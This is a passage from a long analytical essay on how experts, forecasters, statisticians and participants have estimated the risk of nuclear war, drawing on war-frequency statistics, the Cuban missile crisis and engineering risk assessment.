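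The specialists' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2045 was 5%, while the superforecasters' was 1%, according to *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*, the PR Newswire press release announcing the results. Spread evenly over 21 years, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Both annual rates are far below the Delphi figure, but they refer to a narrower event in a different period.

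Reaching 2045 without such a catastrophe would barely favour the superforecasters, since the specialists also gave that outcome a 95% chance. Records on other questions are more informative, and they do not all favour generalists. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes in national borders. This modestly favours the specialists, since estimating the risk of nuclear war partly involves predicting proliferation. But their advantage would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, and would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022.

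Researchers are still comparing skilled forecasters with specialists. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study designed to measure how much the two groups agree on the chance of nuclear use and on what would follow it.

An exchange in 2022 shows more clearly where such a disagreement can come from. In March, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety, a team of successful generalist forecasters, estimated the risk that a nuclear strike would kill a Londoner. J. Peter Scoblic, who had worked on an arms-control treaty for a Senate committee, wrote a critique with his own numbers, and Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute edited it. The table takes both sets of figures from Scoblic and Rosenberg, and the last row gives the product of each set.

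| Question | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not escaped | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, someone still in central London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| All four | 0.028% | 0.44% | 16 |

Scoblic and the forecasters were fairly close on whether a nuclear war would start, but his overall risk was about sixteen times higher than theirs. He reached his 1.25% by putting the chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia at 5%, and the chance that it would turn nuclear at 25%. He started with conventional war because history offers at least some comparable cases. The 25% had weaker support because it combined his own view with the widely varying answers of nuclear experts he had asked informally.

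Scoblic's specialist knowledge was most useful for correcting facts. Samotsvety had argued that the risk was lower than during the Cold War, partly because of new de-escalation methods, and linked to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Scoblic pointed out that the hotline dates from 1963 and that several arms-control treaties had since collapsed. He therefore thought the risk before the invasion should have been higher than the earlier estimate the forecasters seemed to have started from.

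The largest gap in the table is over whether a nuclear war, once begun, would spread to London. Scoblic said strategists had argued about this for decades with very little data, and that even odds would not be unreasonable. He chose 65% partly because leaders under attack may act in anger and haste. He also quoted General John Hyten, then head of the US Strategic Command, who said the command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. The exercise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because officers who design an exercise for nuclear forces have a reason to include a nuclear war. Scoblic was right that 18% implied considerable confidence that leaders could control escalation, but his own 65% was also a judgment on a question he considered open.

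Scoblic did eventually agree with the forecasters on the last figure, 78%. He had first thought the question was about a single tactical weapon, a smaller kind meant for the battlefield, which he estimated would immediately kill about 8% of the people in central London. The forecasters explained that they had included attacks with one or more much larger weapons.

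## Political scientists: counting wars

Other scholars had built a method on the history of conventional war long before Scoblic turned to it. If wars follow regularities, a list of past wars gives a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* explains that the hope is for biases in accounts of individual wars to balance out over many wars.

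The pioneer of this method was a British meteorologist, Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War. Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, took a list of wars by the political scientist Quincy Wright and counted how many began in each year from 1500 to 1931. There were 299 outbreaks in 432 years. He compared the counts with a Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is λ events a year, the chance of exactly x events in a year is:

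P(x) = λ^x × e^(−λ) ÷ x!

Here e is about 2.718, and x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x (0! counts as 1). For Wright's list, λ is 299/432, or about 0.69.

| Outbreaks in the year | Years in Wright's list | Years expected from a Poisson process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216.2 |
| 1 | 142 | 149.7 |
| 2 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |

The formula fits closely, and it also describes deaths from horse kicks and the particles that radioactive substances give off. Richardson suggested that every year offers many occasions for a war to begin, each with a small chance of producing one. He knew that this contradicted the popular belief that one or two people are usually to blame for a war. But he pointed out that marriages also follow statistical patterns, even though a biographer could explain why any particular couple married.

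The constant rate did not hold over longer periods. When Richardson divided the 432 years into blocks of 54, the number of outbreaks ranged from 16 (1716 to 1769) to 54 (1824 to 1877), which is far too uneven for a Poisson process. A Poisson distribution fitted blocks of one or three years, but not blocks of 9, 27 or 54. There was no steady trend either, with 143 outbreaks in the first half of the period and 156 in the second. This makes it hard to derive a base rate for the Cold War, which lasted about as long as the longest blocks. Someone who used the 1716 to 1769 rate to forecast 1824 to 1877 would have expected less than a third of the wars that occurred.

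### The Correlates of War

J. David Singer, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, began the Correlates of War project in 1963. He and his colleagues wanted explicit rules for what counts as a war, so that other researchers could repeat the count and look for conditions, such as alliances or arms build-ups, that tend to accompany wars. The project classifies a conflict as an interstate war only if it involves sustained battles between the armed forces of at least two states and at least 1,000 battle deaths. It also lists lesser disputes, in which governments threaten, display or use force.

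The counting rules affect the result. Richardson counted the First World War as five wars, to make the wars on his list less unequal in size, but it is one war in Singer's data. A rate for the whole world is also a poor guide to any particular pair of states. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (2023), Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues measured 2,369 gaps between successive disputes within the same pair, from 1816 to 2014. There were more very long gaps than a constant rate would produce, which could mean that a pair becomes less likely to fight the longer it stays at peace, or just that some pairs quarrel much more often than others. In either case, an analyst interested in the United States and the Soviet Union could not simply use the rate for the average pair.

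### The long peace

Wars between great powers seem a better comparison, but there are few of them. The political scientist Jack Levy counted nine general wars, each involving at least two-thirds of the great powers, between 1495 and 1945. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, calculated that one began in 2.6% of the years that started without one. When he split the period into three, the rate varied from 0.8% to 6.0%. The rate for the most recent period depends on where the count starts, because the same two world wars give 1.7% a year from 1815 and 5% a year from 1895.

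At 2.6% a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 1991 without a general war is about 30%, so the superpowers might have avoided one by luck. But it is doubtful that the old rate still applied, since nobody used a nuclear weapon in the nine wars until the last weeks of the last one. The Correlates of War data up to 2003 contain only one war between two nuclear-armed states, the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999, after the Cold War had ended.

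In a 1986 article, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of war between the great powers "the long peace" and offered several explanations for it. A system with two dominant powers was simpler than the one with many rivals in 1914, and the two depended little on each other economically, so they had less to quarrel over. Nuclear weapons made their leaders cautious. Satellites let each side watch the other's forces, which reduced the fear of surprise attack, and both came to follow unwritten rules, such as tolerating the other's sphere of influence.

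The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to this peace. In his view, the Second World War had already shown how destructive a major war would be, the United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly content with its outcome, and Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West. He compared nuclear war to a fall from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a fall from the fifth. The first is worse, but people who are reasonably satisfied with life avoid both.

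Robert Jervis, another political scientist, replied that leaders can persuade themselves that they will win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, as several did in 1914. He argued that this is much harder when the enemy can destroy their cities within hours without defeating their army first. The Second World War is also a problem for Mueller's argument, because it began only 21 years after a war that had horrified Europe. Mueller answered that the war in Europe would not have happened without Hitler. He may be right, but if one leader could start a war despite the memory of the first, the memory of the second was not a reliable protection against another.

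The number of peaceful years cannot settle this dispute. Lundgren assumed that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2.5% chance each year of a general war beginning, and he started with no firm view of what share of such wars nuclear threats prevent. Sixty-six years without a general war raised his average estimate of that share from 50% to 65%, but the range he considered plausible still ran from 0.5% to 99.94%. Lundgren acknowledged that even 65% is too high if anything else helped to keep the peace. The peaceful years also support Mueller's explanation, since it too implies that there would be no general war.

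The dispute matters for policy because it is about what governments gained by accepting the danger of nuclear weapons. The weapons created a small chance of a war much worse than the ones they were meant to prevent. They also prevented some major wars if Gaddis was right about nuclear caution, but almost none if Mueller was right.

### A risk that shrinks every year

Mueller thought major war was going out of fashion, as duelling and slavery had. If he was right, the yearly risk should keep falling, and Avenhaus and colleagues worked out what would follow from a steady fall. They assumed a starting probability of nuclear war and an annual reduction factor. Call these p and r, so that the risk is p in the first year, p × r in the second, p × r² in the third, and so on. The cumulative probability over all future time is then:

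P(ever) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − pr) × (1 − pr²) × (1 − pr³) × …

If the yearly risk of nuclear war starts at p and is multiplied by r each year, war is eventually certain when r is exactly 1, because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. When r is less than 1, the risks add up to a finite amount, p ÷ (1 − r), and there is some chance that war never happens.

If the annual risk of nuclear war starts at 1% (p = 1%) and falls by 5% a year (r = 0.95), the probability that one ever happens is about 18%. Roughly 16 of those 18 percentage points come in the first 42 years, and less than 2 come later. If the risk falls by only 2.5% a year, the probability rises to 33%, about the same as if the starting risk had doubled to 2%. If it falls by 1% a year, the probability is 63%. The speed at which governments reduce the risk therefore matters as much as its starting level.

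However, Avenhaus and colleagues showed that war is still eventually certain if the annual percentage reduction in risk shrinks at a constant rate. For example, suppose a 1% annual risk falls by 5% in the first year, 4.5% in the second and 4.05% in the third, with each reduction a tenth smaller than the last. Over time, the risk levels off at about 0.6% a year.

The mathematics is sound, but it needs values for p and r, and nobody had measured either. It also seems unlikely that the danger fell at a constant rate, because relations worsened so much in the early 1980s. The record of wars is little help in estimating r. If the risk of a general war had stayed at 2.5% a year, the chance of 42 years without one would have been about 35%. If the risk had started at 2.5% and fallen by 5% a year, the chance would have been about 64%, less than twice as high.

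### How long the peace would have to last

Clauset (2018), a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion by a more thorough method in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*. He took the 95 interstate wars in Singer's data from 1823 to 2003 and asked whether the pattern after 1945 would be surprising if nothing had changed.

He relied partly on another of Richardson's findings, that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Under a power law, very large events are rare, but much less rare than people expect. In Clauset's fit, wars at least ten times as deadly as a given large war are only about 3.4 times less common. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law but kept the same average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the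 Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that Americans were shrinking.

Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of the wars on his list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, including ten from 1914 onwards, and five began between 1940 and 2003. He simulated many alternative histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones but had sizes drawn at random from the list. About 62% of these histories contained a 64-year stretch with five large wars or fewer. He also extended the simulations beyond 2003 and found that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even if no large wars occurred, this would take only a few decades less.

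The wait is this long mostly because there are so few large wars to count, as Clauset partly acknowledged. He showed only that the danger probably had not changed dramatically. The 62% is also rather high because it is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the period. Someone who already had a reason to single out the years after 1945, such as the invention of the atomic bomb, would want the chance of a lull in those particular years, which is about 15% if large wars arrive at their average rate for the whole period. That is still too high to rule out luck by the usual standards, but it makes the view that nothing changed much harder to defend.

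Clauset also tested something broader than Gaddis had described. He counted the Korean, Vietnam and Iran-Iraq wars as large wars, so more fighting elsewhere could hide a real decline in wars between great powers, a possibility he raised himself. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait to detect a decline.

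Other statisticians have since found evidence of a change in the same data. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all the wars, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest. They found that the most likely date for a shift towards less deadly wars was 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, tested their method on simulated wars, then estimated the number of changes from the data. They found shifts in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. The 1910 and 1950 shifts fall on either side of the two world wars, so the first half of the twentieth century may have been the exception, and the years after 1950 partly a return to normal.

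Some of the disagreement is about whether to count war deaths in absolute numbers or relative to world population. Fagan and colleagues report that Spagat and van Weezel rejected the idea of no change for some definitions of a large war, and preferred the relative measure. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much that almost any record of war will seem to show a decline by this measure. Deaths per head are the right measure of an average person's danger, but Clauset's absolute counts seem more relevant to the probability that a war breaks out.

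The date of any change is unsettled. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) supplements data on battle deaths with the yearly frequency of the word "anti-war" in books. Even a firm date would not identify the cause, because several possible causes emerged in the six years before 1950: two nuclear powers, the dominance of two states, the United Nations and NATO.

### An upper limit

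The post-war record puts a ceiling on the annual risk of general war. According to Lundgren, 66 years without one are compatible, at the usual 5% level, with any annual probability up to 4.4%. For the 46 years to 1991, the same calculation gives about 6%. In 1963, when RAND's Delphi panel estimated the risk at roughly 1.1% a year, only 18 years had passed and the ceiling was about 15%. A political scientist who relied on that record alone could not have ruled out the panel's estimate or one ten times higher.

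Turning a ceiling on general war into one on nuclear war by that route also requires knowing how often a general war would become nuclear. Lundgren assumed 65%, while Scoblic put the figure for a war between NATO and Russia at 25%. With an annual ceiling of 4.4% on general war, these figures give annual ceilings on nuclear war of about 2.9% and 1.1%. Both men had to rely on judgment for this figure because no list of wars includes one between nuclear superpowers. The ceiling also leaves out a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm in peacetime, without a conventional war first.

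A yearly average is even less useful during a crisis. Levy's 2.6% a year is equivalent to about one in a thousand over two weeks, hundreds of times lower than the odds Kennedy reportedly gave for the Cuban missile crisis.

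## The Cuban missile crisis: participants, archives and later scholars

Kennedy could claim expertise on the odds because he had taken part in the crisis, and a few dozen other people could make the same claim. On 16 October 1962 he learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For six days he met privately with advisers in the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and counsel, recalled in a Harvard Gazette article (2007) that most of them had pushed him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert secretly told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

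### Two estimates, 26 years apart

President Kennedy's figure comes from Sorensen's 1965 biography, *Kennedy*, published two years after the assassination. In the passage Scouras quotes, Sorensen wrote that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed to Kennedy "somewhere between one out of three and even". Sorensen was reporting what Kennedy remembered thinking, and he gave no exact date for the remark.

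McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave a much lower figure in his 1988 history, *Danger and Survival*. According to Scouras, he thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as 1 in 100. Bundy had 26 years to reflect, and he was estimating the probability of a narrower event.

The difference in definition explains only part of the gap between Kennedy and Bundy, who also seem to have disagreed about the danger itself. For both men to be right, a war over Cuba could have had only a 2 or 3% chance of becoming nuclear. If Scoblic's 25% chance that a war between NATO and Russia would turn nuclear applied in 1962, Kennedy's odds would imply an 8 to 13% chance of nuclear war. With Lundgren's 65%, the chance would be 22 to 33%. Scouras also thinks that a conventional war begun by the Soviet Union would probably have turned nuclear.

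Scouras notes that intuitive estimates of nuclear risk tend to be either 1% or 50%, which suggests that people can't make fine distinctions about this risk by intuition. Bundy's figure was 1%, and the top of Kennedy's range was 50%.

Both estimates also came from people who wanted to promote a particular account of the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of six decades of writing on the subject, describes how the earliest accounts portrayed a heroic president who made the Soviets back down. Sorensen's book belongs to that period, and high odds of war make the president's achievement more impressive. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen also admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis to hide the explicit deal over the missiles in Turkey. That is a reason to want a second source for the odds, though it doesn't mean he invented them.

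The Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* reports that Bundy believed the chance of nuclear war had fallen with each decade since 1945. In the early 1980s, President Reagan's nuclear policy alarmed Bundy and Robert McNamara, who had been Secretary of Defense during the crisis. A 1997 essay on the website of the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes secret documents, says they began telling the public that American superiority in conventional forces around Cuba, not in nuclear weapons, had resolved the crisis.

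The Harvard Gazette reports that historians, in hindsight, put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Sorensen attributed the same odds to Kennedy, so the historians may have repeated Kennedy's figure from Sorensen without testing it.

### The participants compare memories

From 1987 to 1992, conferences brought surviving participants in the crisis together, first in Florida and at Harvard, then in Moscow, Antigua and Havana. James Blight and David Welch, then at Harvard, helped organise them. Blight called the method "critical oral history". Former officials gave their accounts to scholars and, after the first meeting, to officials from the other side, who could contradict them. The accounts could also be checked against newly released documents.

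American officials disagreed about how dangerous the crisis had been. C. Douglas Dillon, the Secretary of the Treasury, said "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange" (Blight and Welch's book on the meetings, quoted in Hellman 2022, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*). But McNamara wrote in 1986 that he had feared he might not live to see another Saturday night. Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68 and by 1962 an assistant secretary of defense, put the risk at one in ten, according to Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked for the Pentagon during the crisis (2017 memoir, passage reproduced in Milan, *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

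| Participant | Post in October 1962 | Event | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | President | War with the Soviet Union | 33% to 50% |
| Paul Nitze | Assistant Secretary of Defense | Nuclear war | 10% |
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | Nuclear war | Up to 1% |
| C. Douglas Dillon | Secretary of the Treasury | Nuclear exchange | No real risk |

All four had attended ExComm meetings and seen much of the same intelligence. They differed mainly in how they interpreted it, and they could not determine from having been present which interpretation was right. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* puts the US arsenal in October 1962 at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet arsenal at about 3,000. In a first salvo, the Americans could have launched about 3,000 weapons at the Soviet Union, and the Soviets about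 250 at the United States. Dillon and Nitze thought Khrushchev would back down because the Soviet arsenal was so much smaller. McNamara thought that even a few of those 250 weapons would be a catastrophe, and he worried less about a deliberate Soviet decision than about events getting out of everyone's control.

Participants did know some things that outsiders could not, particularly about themselves. At the 1987 meeting in Florida, Bundy read out a letter from Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State. It revealed that on 27 October Kennedy had prepared a way for the head of the United Nations to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, which Kennedy could then accept. Dillon and Nitze had not known about the plan. Kennedy's secret recordings of that day's meetings, whose published transcripts Welch and Blight (1987) introduced, also show him defending such a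 trade against most of his advisers. This evidence suggests that Kennedy would have made a further concession before he invaded, which lowers the estimated odds of war.

But Kennedy's odds concerned what the Soviets would do, which he knew much less about. He had already been wrong about that once, in September 1962, when Sherman Kent's office estimated that putting missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet policy. At a JFK Library forum (2007), a speaker introduced Sorensen with a passage saying that the president had accepted this judgment, perhaps too readily. The Soviet guests at the conferences did not always have direct knowledge either. Garthoff writes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that some of the most important new details at Harvard came from Sergo Mikoyan, who drew on the unpublished memoirs of his father, Khrushchev's deputy.

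The meetings left several of the Americans less sure of their competence. The Los Angeles Times' *Cuba Crisis* reports that former ExComm members admitted they had not known essential facts about their own forces and had been fundamentally wrong about the other side's.

### The weapons in Cuba

The largest surprise came in Havana in January 1992, when a Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment disclosed that Soviet troops had had short-range nuclear missiles to use against an American landing. McNamara and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, both attended the meeting, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*. The Harvard Gazette gives the number of missiles as nine and adds that field commanders could fire them without further orders from the Kremlin. Later research put the total number of tactical nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles and bombs, at about 100.

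The claim that the Soviet commander in Cuba had authority to use nuclear weapons needs qualifying, because Soviet documents that emerged after the conference show that the order giving him this authority was never signed. Moscow told him on 22 October to prepare his forces without using nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it explicitly forbade him to use them without its approval. He probably had the physical means to disobey, since the weapons had no locks that only Moscow could open. It is also uncertain whether his officers would have obeyed Moscow if American marines had been overrunning them.

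The advisers who favoured invading Cuba were recommending a far more dangerous course than they realised, because they did not know about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons on the island. Suppose an adviser thought there was a 20% chance of an invasion and a 5% chance that it would lead to nuclear use. He would put the chance of nuclear use through an invasion at 1%. If he then learned about the tactical weapons and raised the second figure to 50%, his estimate would rise to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could judge Kennedy's intentions perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

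### The submarine B-59

The best-known discovery about the crisis concerns a Soviet submarine. On 1 October 1962 four diesel submarines left the Soviet Arctic coast for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft hunted them and used practice depth charges, which are small explosives, to signal them to surface. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Kennedy and his advisers discussed this procedure at one of their meetings. They did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

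On 27 October an American force found the submarine B-59, whose batteries were almost exhausted. Valentin Savitsky was its captain, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board. In the usual version, which Scouras repeats, Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but firing it required the consent of three officers, and Arkhipov refused.

American logs confirm that ships tracked the submarine and dropped the charges, and a patrol report describes sonar picking up the sound of slamming hatches. The only evidence of what Savitsky said and did is testimony, most of it from people who were not present.

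| Source | Where he was | What he reported |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, radio intercept officer | On B-59, but not in the conning tower | Savitsky flew into a rage, consulted two officers, then surfaced |
| Vasily Arkhipov, in 1997 | In the conning tower with Savitsky | On surfacing, the captain was blinded and confused, and could have dived and used his weapons |
| Ryurik Ketov, in 2012 | In command of another submarine | Savitsky ordered a dive and the nuclear torpedo after surfacing; Arkhipov calmed him |

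The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi made Orlov's account public, first in a Russian newspaper in 1995 and later, at greater length, in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In the longer version, Savitsky shouts "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then controls his temper, talks to Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decides to surface. Orlov describes a consultation, not a vote in which a captain and a political officer chose to fire and a third man vetoed them.

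In Ketov's account, Savitsky's outburst came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft were flying low overhead with searchlights and firing their guns. Savitsky thought the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Savitsky might have lost his temper twice, once under water and once on the surface, but it is at least as likely that one story changed as people retold it.

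Arkhipov was the only eyewitness in the tower who spoke publicly about the incident, and he said little. In the talk printed in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described what the captain could have done but left out his own part and any order to use a nuclear weapon. He was angry about the newspaper article, which he saw as an attempt to defame the Soviet navy. Savitsky had died by then. The submarine commanders didn't mention the incident in a report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962.

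That silence isn't strong evidence against the story. The commanders had an obvious reason to hide such an episode from Moscow, and the National Security Archive concludes that they tried to suppress it for almost forty years. The Archive takes Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation. This seems reasonable, because he was defending the navy and would hardly have raised the possibility of a nuclear attack if nothing of the kind had come up. Others from B-59 later supported the claim about the torpedo, although none of them had seen the exchange in the tower. Savitsky, exhausted and frightened, probably at least spoke of using the torpedo, but how close he came to firing it is much less certain.

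The general danger doesn't depend on his exact words. Savranskaya's *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) uses interviews and declassified documents to argue that bad communications and broken equipment may have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. The National Security Archive (2012) lists the extreme temperatures on board as another factor. American forces were pressing the submarines to surface without knowing that they carried nuclear weapons.

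Hellman thinks the submarine encounters alone justify his estimate that a crisis like that of 1962 has more than a 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war. That inference seems hasty. Reaching 10% from these encounters alone would require about a one in three chance that the captain fired and, if he did, another one in three chance that governments failed to stop at one torpedo at sea. Neither figure is absurd, but the testimony is not precise enough to support either.

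It is also unclear how far the discovery about the submarine B-59 should have changed anyone's mind. Scouras points out that Kennedy and Bundy, though they didn't know about the submarine, could have allowed for incidents of that kind when they gave their odds. A careful forecaster leaves some room for things he hasn't thought of, and one who had left enough could learn about B-59 and keep the same number. Bundy probably had more reason to revise his, since he put a lot of weight on the caution of the two leaders, who didn't directly control what happened on the submarine.

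### How specialists judged the endings

Scholars who study the crisis now know far more about it than any participant did in 1962. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, later known for his forecasting tournaments, and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tested how well professional observers of world politics turn such knowledge into probabilities. Their paper, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2001 and went online in 2017.

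In one exercise, the experts named the point at which some form of peaceful ending had become inevitable, then estimated how likely a peaceful ending had been at earlier dates in the crisis. In the other, they named the point at which every more violent ending had become impossible, then estimated how likely such endings had been at earlier dates. The probabilities they gave to a peaceful ending rose as the crisis went on, and those they gave to more violent endings fell.

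The crisis could end either peacefully or more violently, so on any given date the probabilities of the two endings should add up to 100%. When the experts judged all the violent endings together, their totals were only slightly above 100%. Tetlock and Lebow then had experts judge the violent endings in six separate groups, a method called unpacking. They divided the endings by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, and by whether it killed fewer than 100 people, more than 100 with conventional weapons only, or more than 100 with nuclear weapons. The experts' probabilities for the six groups added up to much more than their probability for all the violent endings together, which pushed the totals with peace well above 100%.

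In an invented example, an expert puts a peaceful ending at 75% and all violent endings together at 25%. Asked about the six groups of violent endings one at a time, he says 12%, 8%, 5%, 8%, 6% and 3%. These add up to 42%, which brings the total with peace to 117%. He has learned nothing new about 1962, but thinking about each ending separately made it easier to imagine, and he didn't lower his other estimates enough to compensate.

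Specialists who believed that general laws explain history, and who liked settled explanations, were more likely to reject suggestions that events could easily have gone another way. Experts who were more willing to explore alternatives avoided that rigidity, but they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

If an expert gives 25% for the whole and 42% for the parts, at least one answer must be wrong, but the experiment does not show which. People who consider "war" as a single possibility may overlook ways it could begin, in which case the longer list corrects a real mistake. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distrust estimates made straight after reading such a list. Hellman sets out eleven facts about the crisis, including the torpedoes, the battlefield weapons and an American spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace, and then asks readers to judge the risk.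 Most will give a higher number than they would have before, partly because of the evidence and partly because they have gone through the dangers one by one.

The same problem affects comparisons between different people's estimates. Ellsberg thought the danger on 27 October was greater than Nitze's one in ten, citing the submarine and the Cuban gunners whose aim was improving by the hour. He was arguing from particular paths to war, while Bundy gave one figure for the crisis as a whole. Part of the difference between their estimates could come from the form of the question, even if they agreed on every fact.

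### What one crisis can show

The archives and the testimony establish that several paths to nuclear use existed in October 1962. American leaders considered an invasion, and Soviet troops had nuclear weapons they could have used against it. The US Navy harassed Soviet submarines that could have fired back with a nuclear torpedo. These findings matter even without a probability because they identify problems governments could fix, such as bad communications with submarines.

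Even knowing the plans of leaders or officers does not establish how often they would have taken those paths. On 23 October ExComm agreed that if Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, the United States would probably destroy the missile site responsible. Four days later Soviet forces shot one down, killing the pilot, and Kennedy decided to wait. An analyst who had read the plan would have predicted an air strike, while one who knew only that Kennedy waited might conclude that he always would have. Kennedy faced the decision only once, so nobody can observe how often he would have chosen differently.

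The peaceful outcome of the crisis, like that of the Cold War as a whole, is weak evidence of how likely war was. It favours an estimate of 2% over one of 50% by only about two to one. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war are even harder to tell apart. If ten crises this severe had all ended without nuclear war, the record would still favour Bundy's estimate of 1% over one of 10%, which Hellman thinks is too low, by less than three to one.

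## Accidents, false alarms and engineering risk analysis

Martin Hellman's figure for a crisis like the one in 1962 is part of a longer calculation. Hellman is an electrical engineer at Stanford, best known for helping to invent public-key cryptography. He wants to apply probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for reactors and spacecraft, to nuclear deterrence.

Hellman's example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash until July 2000. He describes that crash as four steps: a tyre burst after hitting debris, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had gone through all four steps before, but Concorde tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures pierced a tank. Engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the last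 two steps from fires on other aircraft, multiplied the four probabilities, and perhaps grounded the fleet before the crash.

War by accident seemed a good candidate for this method, because much of it involves equipment that engineers can test.

### Accidental explosions and accidental wars

RAND's early study of the equipment, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, October 1958), proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more sensors that would stop a warhead from firing unless they detected the conditions of an authorised attack. Albert Madansky, a statistician who worked on the study, argued that the risk could be above zero even though no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. Some people had taken that record as proof of safety.

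A clean record does put a ceiling on the risk. Suppose n weapons have had accidents and none has exploded. At the usual 5% level, the chance of an explosion in each accident could still be as high as p, where:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

According to Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War*, by 1962 people worried about accidental war were citing 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion. With no explosions in 50 failures, the chance of an explosion per failure could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 50 failures would have a 95% chance of including at least one explosion. The record therefore could not show that the weapons were safe, so engineers had to examine the switches, wiring and explosives instead.

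They also had to decide how much risk was acceptable. In 1957 the Sandia laboratory, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, produced a report on accidental explosions. Hellman explains in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* that it assumed such explosions could acceptably kill about as many Americans in an average year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. To take invented figures, if natural disasters killed 500 people a year and an explosion would kill 100,000, this rule would permit one explosion every 200 years. The report built on a 1955 Army study that the Federation of American Scientists describes as apparently unavailable.

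From 1968 the Pentagon set a much stricter standard for new weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. If 30,000 weapons exactly met the standard for normal conditions, the chance that any of them would explode in storage over their lifetimes would be about one in 33,000. But these limits were design requirements rather than measured risks, and many older weapons did not meet them. A history by a former Sandia official, obtained by the National Security Archive, quotes a weapons laboratory's view that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

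Even a perfect estimate of the chance of an explosion would not give the chance of a war:

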